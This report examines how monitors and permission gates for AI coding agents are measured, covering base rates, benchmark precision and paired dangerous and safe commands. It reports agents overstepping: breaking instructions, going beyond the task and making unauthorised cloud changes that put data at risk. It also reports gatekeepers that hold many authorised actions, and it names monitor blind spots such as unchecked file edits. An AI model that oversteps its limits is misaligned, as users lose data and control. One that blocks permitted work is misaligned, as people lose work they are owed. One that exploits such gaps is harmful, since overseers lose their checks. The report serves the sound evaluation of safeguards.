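Users chose their own mode, so the result is less impressive than it would be if the sessions were otherwise alike. Anthropic advises people to review actions themselves when they make important changes to live systems, and the Gusto engineer does this. If many others do the same, manual sessions have more opportunities for severe harm, and their share would be higher even if people and the gate were equally good at stopping it.

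The percentages also leave out how often the safety systems flagged each kind of session. Here is an invented example in which the two modes are equally safe:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Auto mode looks better here only because the safety systems flagged more of its harmless sessions. The real figures could also be biased in the other direction. Claude works longer without interruption under auto mode, so each session may contain more actions and more chances to cause harm.

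Mistakes by the model that graded the sessions also matter, because serious harm was uncommon even in this sample. Suppose the model wrongly reported serious harm in 2% of the sessions that had none and identified all the real cases. The true shares would then be about 4.4% and 0.4%, and auto mode's relative advantage would be much larger than reported. If the model wrongly reported serious harm more often in one kind of session than in the other, the gap could shrink or disappear. Anthropic gives no session counts, so readers can't calculate how much of the difference might be due to chance.

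The comparison agrees with the study of 1,053 testers, in which the gate blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. On its own, however, the comparison is weak evidence that auto mode caused the difference. Anthropic could have learned more by introducing the new default for randomly chosen accounts first and then comparing serious harm across all their sessions.

### How often agents act unsafely

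An alert's value depends on the base rate, but published figures for how often agents misbehave vary widely. The largest count any objection from the user. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to make their logs public. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. In an earlier release of the dataset, the figures were 41% and 5%.

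Most of these objections had little to do with safety. A model that rated the sessions from 0 to 100 gave 87.5% of them at least 50, so agents often did what users wanted after some correction. The interruption rate also depends on the unit. The sessions contained about 229,000 user prompts and two million tool calls, so interruptions occurred in 4.5% of turns but only about once per 200 tool calls.

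*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower definition, counting only breakdowns that had led the developer to object. It combined an earlier release of SWE-chat with logs from another source, for a total of 20,574 sessions in 1,639 repositories. A language model searched the sessions for these breakdowns, and a second pass discarded reports that the conversation did not support, keeping 16,118 of 29,896. Human reviewers judged about 93% of a sample of the remaining reports to be genuine.

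A common mistake in the discarded reports was criticising the agent for something the developer had not minded. An agent monitor can make the same mistake if it applies its own standard of good behaviour instead of the user's.

In 38.3% of the 16,118 breakdowns, the agent broke an explicit instruction, and in 10.2% it went beyond the task. (A breakdown could belong to more than one category.) Breaking an instruction was often harmless, as when an agent kept asking for confirmation after the user had told it not to, but some agents made unauthorised changes to cloud systems that put users' data at risk. Tang and colleagues found that 90.5% of the breakdowns made extra work for the developer or reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage to a system. This leaves about 1,530 that may have been more serious, or seven for every 100 sessions. That estimate is rough, because the model's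 severity labels agreed with those of human experts only 64% of the time.

The type of tool also affects the figures. Failures to follow instructions made up 49% of breakdowns in terminal sessions and 32% in code editors, while going beyond the task was more common in editors. The rate of breakdowns fell over time, but failures to follow instructions became a larger share of them. A base rate measured with one tool or in one year may therefore be wrong for another tool or year.

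The records from the two studies and the companies compare as follows:

| What counts | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| User corrects, rejects or reports a failure (Baumann and colleagues) | turn | 45.7% |
| User interrupts (Baumann and colleagues) | turn | 4.5% |
| Any confirmed breakdown (Tang and colleagues) | session | 78 per 100 |
| Agent goes beyond the task (Tang and colleagues) | session | 8 per 100 |
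| Auto mode denies an action at Gusto (Vorwerck) | session | about 10% |
| Auto-review denies an action (Trębacz and colleagues) | request to leave the sandbox | about 1% |
| The same denials (Trębacz and colleagues) | any action | 0.07% |

The rate was lower still for OpenAI's internal monitor, which raised about 1,000 alerts of at least moderate severity in tens of millions of records, or at most 0.01%.

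None of these figures is the true base rate. The studies of developers' objections count many harmless annoyances but miss unsafe actions that developers never noticed. A tired user who approves a dangerous command and never discovers the damage won't complain, so the agent looks safer than it is. Counts of denials include false alarms and leave out misses. The developers in both studies also worked in public repositories, where they may have had less to lose than a company with a live database.

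Sessions in SWE-chat contain about 111 tool calls on average. If the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied had the same average, and each case of going beyond the task involved one tool call, roughly one call in 1,400 would be overeager. The true rate is probably higher, because many of their sessions were short exchanges in a code editor. But many overeager actions do no harm, so the share of calls that a gate should block could be well below 1 in 1,000.

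The base rate may be much higher among the actions a gate checks than among all actions. In OpenAI's snapshot, only 7.2% of actions reached the reviewer. If these included all the overeager ones, a rate of 1 in 1,400 among all actions would become about 1 in 100 among those reviewed. In the worked example for auto mode, increasing the base rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 raised precision from 17% to 68%. To estimate how many of its alerts will be true, a company therefore has to know both how often its agents misbehave and which actions skip the gate.

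## Benchmark tests of agent monitors

Researchers already know the correct answer for each case in a benchmark, so they can count a monitor's misses, which is hard to do with records of daily use. But benchmarks contain a far higher proportion of unsafe cases than real use does, which changes what their scores mean.

### Why benchmarks contain so many unsafe actions

Unsafe actions are so rare in real use that writing examples takes much less work than collecting them. Even when a test tempts agents to misbehave, they may rarely do so. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested three coding agents on small programs with planted opportunities to break the rules, such as an access token with very broad permissions. The agents attempted a forbidden request in only 5 of 90 steps. A simple filter blocked all five, but five cases are too few to measure recall. A filter that missed a third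 of forbidden requests would still have a 13% chance of catching all five.

Dhuri also ran automatic checkers over the agents' code to look for certain kinds of bug. The checkers raised 31 alerts, all false. The agents had written no bugs of those kinds, so the base rate was zero and any alert would have been false, even from a better checker.

Benchmark designers avoid such empty results by building their cases around hazards. *SABER* (Hu, Tang et al., 2026) gives coding agents 716 tasks. Each request is reasonable, but the project contains malicious instructions, a convenient but risky way to do the job, or a warning that the requested action would do damage there. The researchers kept a task only if the unsafe outcome could happen and they could detect it. A set built this way excludes the thousands of routine actions in which nothing could go wrong.

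Other benchmarks include safe cases, but only about as many as unsafe ones. In *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026), the right answer is to stop in 50 of 106 cases. In one part of the benchmark in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), two thirds of the sessions are harmful.

### Which scores carry over to real use

Suppose a monitor catches 80% of unsafe actions and flags 10% of safe ones. Its scores on a balanced benchmark and in real use would be as follows:

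| | Half of actions unsafe | 1 in 1,000 unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 89% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| F1 score | 0.84 | 0.016 |

Recall and the false-positive rate stay the same in real use because each is calculated from only one kind of action, harmful or harmless. Precision, F1 and accuracy are calculated from both kinds, so they change with the mix even though the monitor is the same. In real use, precision and F1 fall sharply, while accuracy rises slightly.

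Pramod and colleagues leave out F1 for this reason and report recall at a false-positive rate below 10%. This makes their results easier to apply elsewhere, but the limit still allows many false alarms. If 1 session in 1,000 were harmful, a monitor that caught every harmful session and flagged 10% of the others would have a precision of 1%.

They also check when the monitor raises its first alert. An alert counts as well timed if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and no later than the action that completes the harm. Some of their monitors distinguished harmful sessions from harmless ones well, with an AUROC of at least 0.95. But in one of the two kinds of attack they studied, all 17 monitor configurations timed their alerts poorly. A recall figure that includes late alerts therefore overstates how much damage a gate would prevent.

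Even recall and the false-positive rate carry over only if the cases are similar. Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck, the monitor that checks for goals the user did not set, on two benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the underlying model. AgentDojo contains recordings of agents doing tasks such as banking and booking travel. AgentDrift contains artificial sessions, and 27% of the safe ones in this test were designed to be hard to tell from attacks.

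| | AgentDojo | AgentDrift |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88.3% | 87.4% |
| False-positive rate | 3.8% | 31.3% |
| Precision if 2% of sessions are attacks | 32% | 5.4% |

The monitor caught almost the same share of attacks on both benchmarks, but its false-positive rate was eight times as high on AgentDrift. The false-positive rate on one benchmark was therefore a poor guide to the rate on the other.

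Recall can also fail to carry over, especially for a detector that has learned the quirks of one benchmark. Abbasi and colleagues trained a detector on the words in each session. It had an AUROC of 0.996 when trained and tested on different tasks within AgentDojo, but only 0.52, barely better than guessing, when trained on AgentDrift and tested on AgentDojo. Five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked AgentDojo sessions and in none of the harmless ones, so a detector could do well on AgentDojo without learning anything about how a hijacked agent behaves. The filters for code warnings that Kang and colleagues re-examined had a similar fault, because some of their inputs revealed the answer.

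### A stress test with ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues published the first independent test of Claude Code's auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, in April 2026. They wrote 128 prompts about four routine jobs: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and cleaning up build files. The user's aim was always clear, but the prompts varied in how precisely they named the target, how much the action could affect and how risky the setting was.

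The agent took 253 actions that changed something. A second model judged whether each one was safe, with some checking by people. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unsafe actions, with a 95% confidence interval of 73.8% to 87.4%. Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study, gives the overall counts, which match the published percentages. The rates for the actions that the monitor checked make it possible to work out the rest:

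| | Blocked | Checked and allowed | Never checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 27 | 64 | 51 | 142 |
| Safe | 22 | 47 | 42 | 111 |
| Total | 49 | 111 | 93 | 253 |

The 93 unchecked actions were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without running the monitor. They account for 51 of the 115 misses, or 44%.

The monitor blocked 27 of 142 unsafe actions (a recall of 19.0%) and 22 of 111 safe ones (a false-positive rate of 19.8%). The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.96, so a block was almost no evidence that an action was unsafe. Unsafe actions made up 56% of all actions and 55% of blocked ones. If 1 in 1,000 such actions were unsafe, about 1 in 1,000 blocked actions would be unsafe too.

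Some of this result could be due to chance. If the actions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the likelihood ratio would run from about 0.6 to 1.6. Even 1.6 is far below the 207.5 implied by Anthropic's figures.

Blocks carried little information even among the 160 actions that the monitor checked, so the unchecked file edits are not the reason. The monitor blocked 29.7% of the unsafe actions in this group and 31.9% of the safe ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.93. Sending it file edits would therefore help only if it distinguished safe from unsafe edits better than it did for the other actions.

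The monitor may have responded more to how dangerous an action looked than to whether the user had authorised it. The miss rate fell from 94.4% to 77.6% when a request could affect more objects, and the false-positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8% when the setting was riskier.

### Why the maker's figures are so different

Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 17% of real overeager actions and blocked 0.4% of ordinary safe ones. Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict these figures, because the two evaluations covered fundamentally different work. Most actions in daily use are easy to judge, and the stress test left those out.

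Together, the two sets of figures limit how common ambiguous cases could have been in Anthropic's samples. If auto mode blocks 19.8% of ambiguous safe actions in any sample, such actions can have made up at most 2% of the safe actions in Anthropic's, since a larger share would by itself have pushed the false-positive rate above 0.4%. By the same reasoning, up to about a fifth of the unsafe actions could have been the kind that auto mode misses 81% of the time. Ambiguity may well be more common among unsafe actions, because a vague request gives an agent more room to go too far.

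The labels are also open to dispute. Serdar and Mertayak point out that blocking an action may be defensible when it is unclear what the user authorised. If half of the 22 false blocks were really correct, the likelihood ratio would rise to about 2.3, but a block would still be weak evidence.

A stress test like this can show where a gate fails and whether a new version does better on the same cases. The researchers chose how many ambiguous requests to include, so the test can't measure how often the gate fails in a normal week. The test also came four months before Anthropic made auto mode the default, and the company has since changed the model behind auto mode.

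### When the evidence clears a risky action

Serdar and Mertayak found almost the opposite pattern in tests of language models as gatekeepers. Each of their 106 cases describes an action that an agent is about to take at work, along with the available evidence. The model must let the agent proceed or hold the action for review. They tested 30 combinations of a model and a reasoning setting.

In one case, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 benefit recipients. A legal review has found the method of calculating the debts unlawful. All 30 combinations correctly held the action. In a matching case, the agent is about to send a single notice, and signed checks confirm that the debt is lawful and that the agency followed the correct procedure. Twenty-four of the 30 combinations still held the notice.

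Overall, the models wrongly held 28.1% of authorised actions but allowed only 1.0% of unsafe ones. The likelihood ratio is about 3.5. If 1 action in 1,000 were unsafe, the models would make roughly 284 false holds for each correct one.

Auto mode missed far more unsafe actions in the other benchmark, but the two tests posed different problems. The requests in that benchmark were ambiguous and left out the information needed to tell what the user had authorised. In this one, the case description includes that information, and models err mainly by giving an obvious sign of danger more weight than the evidence that the action is safe. The models here also read short descriptions under a general instruction, whereas auto mode is a finished product that judged real commands.

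A gatekeeper can score respectably on this benchmark and still be useless in practice. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, allowed no unsafe actions with reasoning off and had an average accuracy of 58.5%, better than a coin toss. But it held 80.4% of the authorised actions. Nearly all actions in real use are authorised, so its accuracy there would be close to 20%.

The results depend heavily on who decides which actions are safe. Three human raters also labelled the cases, and their majority verdict matched the answer key 87.7% of the time. When scored against the raters' majority verdict instead of the answer key, the models wrongly held 41.1% of safe actions and allowed 0.36% of unsafe ones.

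The choice of labels matters even more for a comparison that Serdar and Mertayak emphasise. Models were right on 98.5% of cases modelled on well-known incidents, but on only 63.8% of similar-looking cases that included evidence clearing the action. With the raters' labels, this gap shrinks from about 35 percentage points to about four. They also acknowledge that the safe cases may have been harder to judge. The direction of the errors is therefore better established than their size.

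### Dangerous commands and their safe twins

One way to avoid disputes over labels is to build cases in pairs. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove old build files and compile a program again, and the agent proposes this command:

```
make clean && make
```

The word `clean` refers to instructions stored in the project. In one project these instructions delete only the build files, and in another they delete the source code as well. A monitor that reads only the request and the command receives the same input in both cases, so it must block both at the same rate, apart from random variation. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, however capable the underlying model is.

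Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, turned this idea into a benchmark of 102 dangerous tasks, each with a safe twin. Both tasks in a pair have the same request and command and differ only in the code that the command runs. The twin's command is harmless, so blocking it is always a false alarm. As a check, the researchers showed two models the full code and its effects, and the models gave the expected verdict in all 1,224 trials. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) also uses paired scenarios, but to test whether a change in the agent's surroundings makes a planned action unsafe.

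Wu and colleagues built a gate called CAPER, which runs each command in a sealed-off environment before deciding whether to approve it. CAPER records changes to files, attempts to use the network and the command's output, and summarises them for a language model. If the model approves, CAPER keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

| Gate | Harmful commands blocked | Safe twins blocked | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm |
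|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | not applicable | 71.6% |
| Auto mode | 3.9% | 3.9% | 62.7% |
| CAPER's model without the effects | not given | 61.8% | 17.6% |
| CAPER | 84.3% | 1.0% | 7.8% |

Without the evidence about effects, CAPER's model prevented much of the harm but blocked most of the safe twins. With the evidence, it blocked one of the 102 safe twins. The likelihood ratio is about 86, but this estimate rests on a single false block, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 16 to 400. If 1 command in 1,000 were dangerous and the same rates held, about 8% of CAPER's blocks would be correct.

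Auto mode blocked four harmful commands and four safe twins, a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, as one would expect from a monitor that does not receive the output of earlier commands. Its low false-positive rate here does not show that it can tell harmful commands from safe ones, because it let almost every command through. Wu and colleagues used one of OpenAI's models as auto mode's classifier, so the test measures Anthropic's design more than the product its customers use.

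CAPER's figure of 1.0% counts only blocks of the command that completes the task, so it leaves out blocks of other commands that agents run along the way. CAPER blocked at least one command in 107 of the 204 tasks. Only 102 of the 204 were dangerous, so at least five safe twins had some command blocked. Some of these blocks may have been correct, because an agent can do something harmful of its own accord even in a safe project.

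The experiment also gives some evidence about what agents do after a correct block. In one dangerous task, the user asked for a database migration, but the command would also have deleted three tables. CAPER's summary showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration. Agents completed 60.8% of the dangerous tasks safely with CAPER, compared with 17.6% without a gate. A correct block therefore often led to a safe solution, but the twins produced too few false blocks to tell whether agents also recover from those.

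### Results without safe twins

Wu and colleagues also tested the gates on 682 of the SABER tasks. These tasks have no twins, so the results combine the benefit of correct blocks with the damage from false ones. Compared with no gate, CAPER cut the share of tasks that ended in harm by about two thirds, from 19.7% to 6.7%, but the share that the agent safely completed also fell, from 57.4% to 48.6%.

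Some of the lost work was presumably unavoidable, because in about a third of the tasks the project contained evidence that the requested action was dangerous. But CAPER blocked at least one command in 78.8% of the tasks, and without safe versions of the tasks, we can't tell how many of those blocks were mistakes.

The comparison between CAPER and auto mode is fairest when both gates run inside Claude Code. In that setup, 14.8% of SABER tasks ended in harm with auto mode and 10.0% with CAPER. Safe completion rates were nearly the same, at 44.0% with auto mode and 45.5% with CAPER. CAPER's advantage was much smaller than on the paired tasks, which Wu and colleagues built around the kind of hidden effect that CAPER checks for.

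SABER's own scoring program raised false alarms. It relied partly on the text of commands, and it sometimes counted a search for the name of a file-copying program as an attempt to copy files, or a check of a script's syntax as running the script. Wu and colleagues corrected such errors for every gate, which lowered the measured rate of harm from 22.9% to 19.7% without a gate and from 9.0% to 6.7% with CAPER. They had an interest in the outcome, but CAPER also had the lowest rate under the original scoring.

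### Evidence about what the code does

Static analysers also raise fewer false alarms when they have better information about what a program does. An analyser that examines only one function can't detect whether another function has already checked the data. At Tencent, the language-model filter removed far more false alarms once it received the conditions under which the program would reach each suspected bug.

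CAPER runs the code, so it is closer to testing than to static analysis. Wu and colleagues also tried something more like static analysis, in which a model read the relevant files and predicted what the command would do. This reduced harm to 3.9%, but the gate still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. It blocked every twin that used a compiled program, which the model could not read, and half of the others. The researchers suggest that the gate blocks these commands as a precaution because a prediction leaves their safety uncertain.

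Giving the model more text helped less than giving it evidence about effects. Without that evidence, showing the model the whole conversation instead of just the command reduced harm from 44.1% to 17.6% but increased false blocks from 52.0% to 61.8%, so the gate mostly became stricter. When the model received the command and its observed effects but no conversation, 1.0% of dangerous tasks ended in harm and the gate blocked no twins.

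That result would probably not hold for ambiguous requests. In the paired tasks, the user could never have wanted the harm, so knowing the effects was enough. If a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", a trial run can list the branches that would disappear but can't show whether the user wanted to keep them. To find out, the monitor needs access to the conversation and sometimes has to ask the user.

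Wu and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. CAPER cannot undo effects outside its sealed environment, so they switched off network access, which many real tasks need. It checks only shell commands, and a program that behaves differently the next time it runs could still do harm. They did not test attackers who adapt to the gate. The 102 pairs come from just 13 small projects, and they ran each task only once with each gate, so the results are less certain than the number of tasks suggests. A typical decision took about three seconds with or without the extra evidence.

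### Harm prevented and work lost

A gate that blocks everything prevents all harm, so a benchmark must also measure how much useful work the gate blocks. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests a gate on actions that the agent never tried. For each task, it gives the gate some actions that the task requires and others that it does not. One score is the share of required actions that the gate allows. The other is the share of unnecessary actions that it allows, with much more weight on those that could do irreversible harm.

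This method measures how good the gate is separately from how the agent behaves. In an ordinary test, a gate can look safe because the agent never attempted anything dangerous. Sharma and colleagues tested five gates, including auto mode. Two of them allowed almost the same weighted share of unnecessary actions, but agents completed 37 percentage points more of their harmless tasks with one than with the other.

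However, an unnecessary action may be safe. If the task is to update a rent payment, the benchmark classifies checking the account balance as an action the gate should refuse. Such actions have a low weight, which limits their effect on the score, but the score still measures more than how well the gate blocks dangerous actions.

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured harm and lost work under the built-in security settings of six coding agents, in 2,500 trials of 23 tasks that all contained an attack. Cutting off network access reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 57.1% to 0.8%, but it also reduced task completion by 24.5 percentage points. A read-only mode reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 8.3% to 0.8% and task completion by 34.0 points.

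The tradeoff looks reasonable within the benchmark, where cutting off the network lost less than half a completed task for each attack it stopped. If only 1 task in 1,000 contained an attack, and cutting off the network reduced completion of the other tasks by the same amount as in the benchmark, it would lose about 435 completed tasks for each attack it stopped. The read-only mode would lose about 4,500.

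A list of forbidden commands reduced the harm from attacks, and agents completed slightly more tasks with it than without it.
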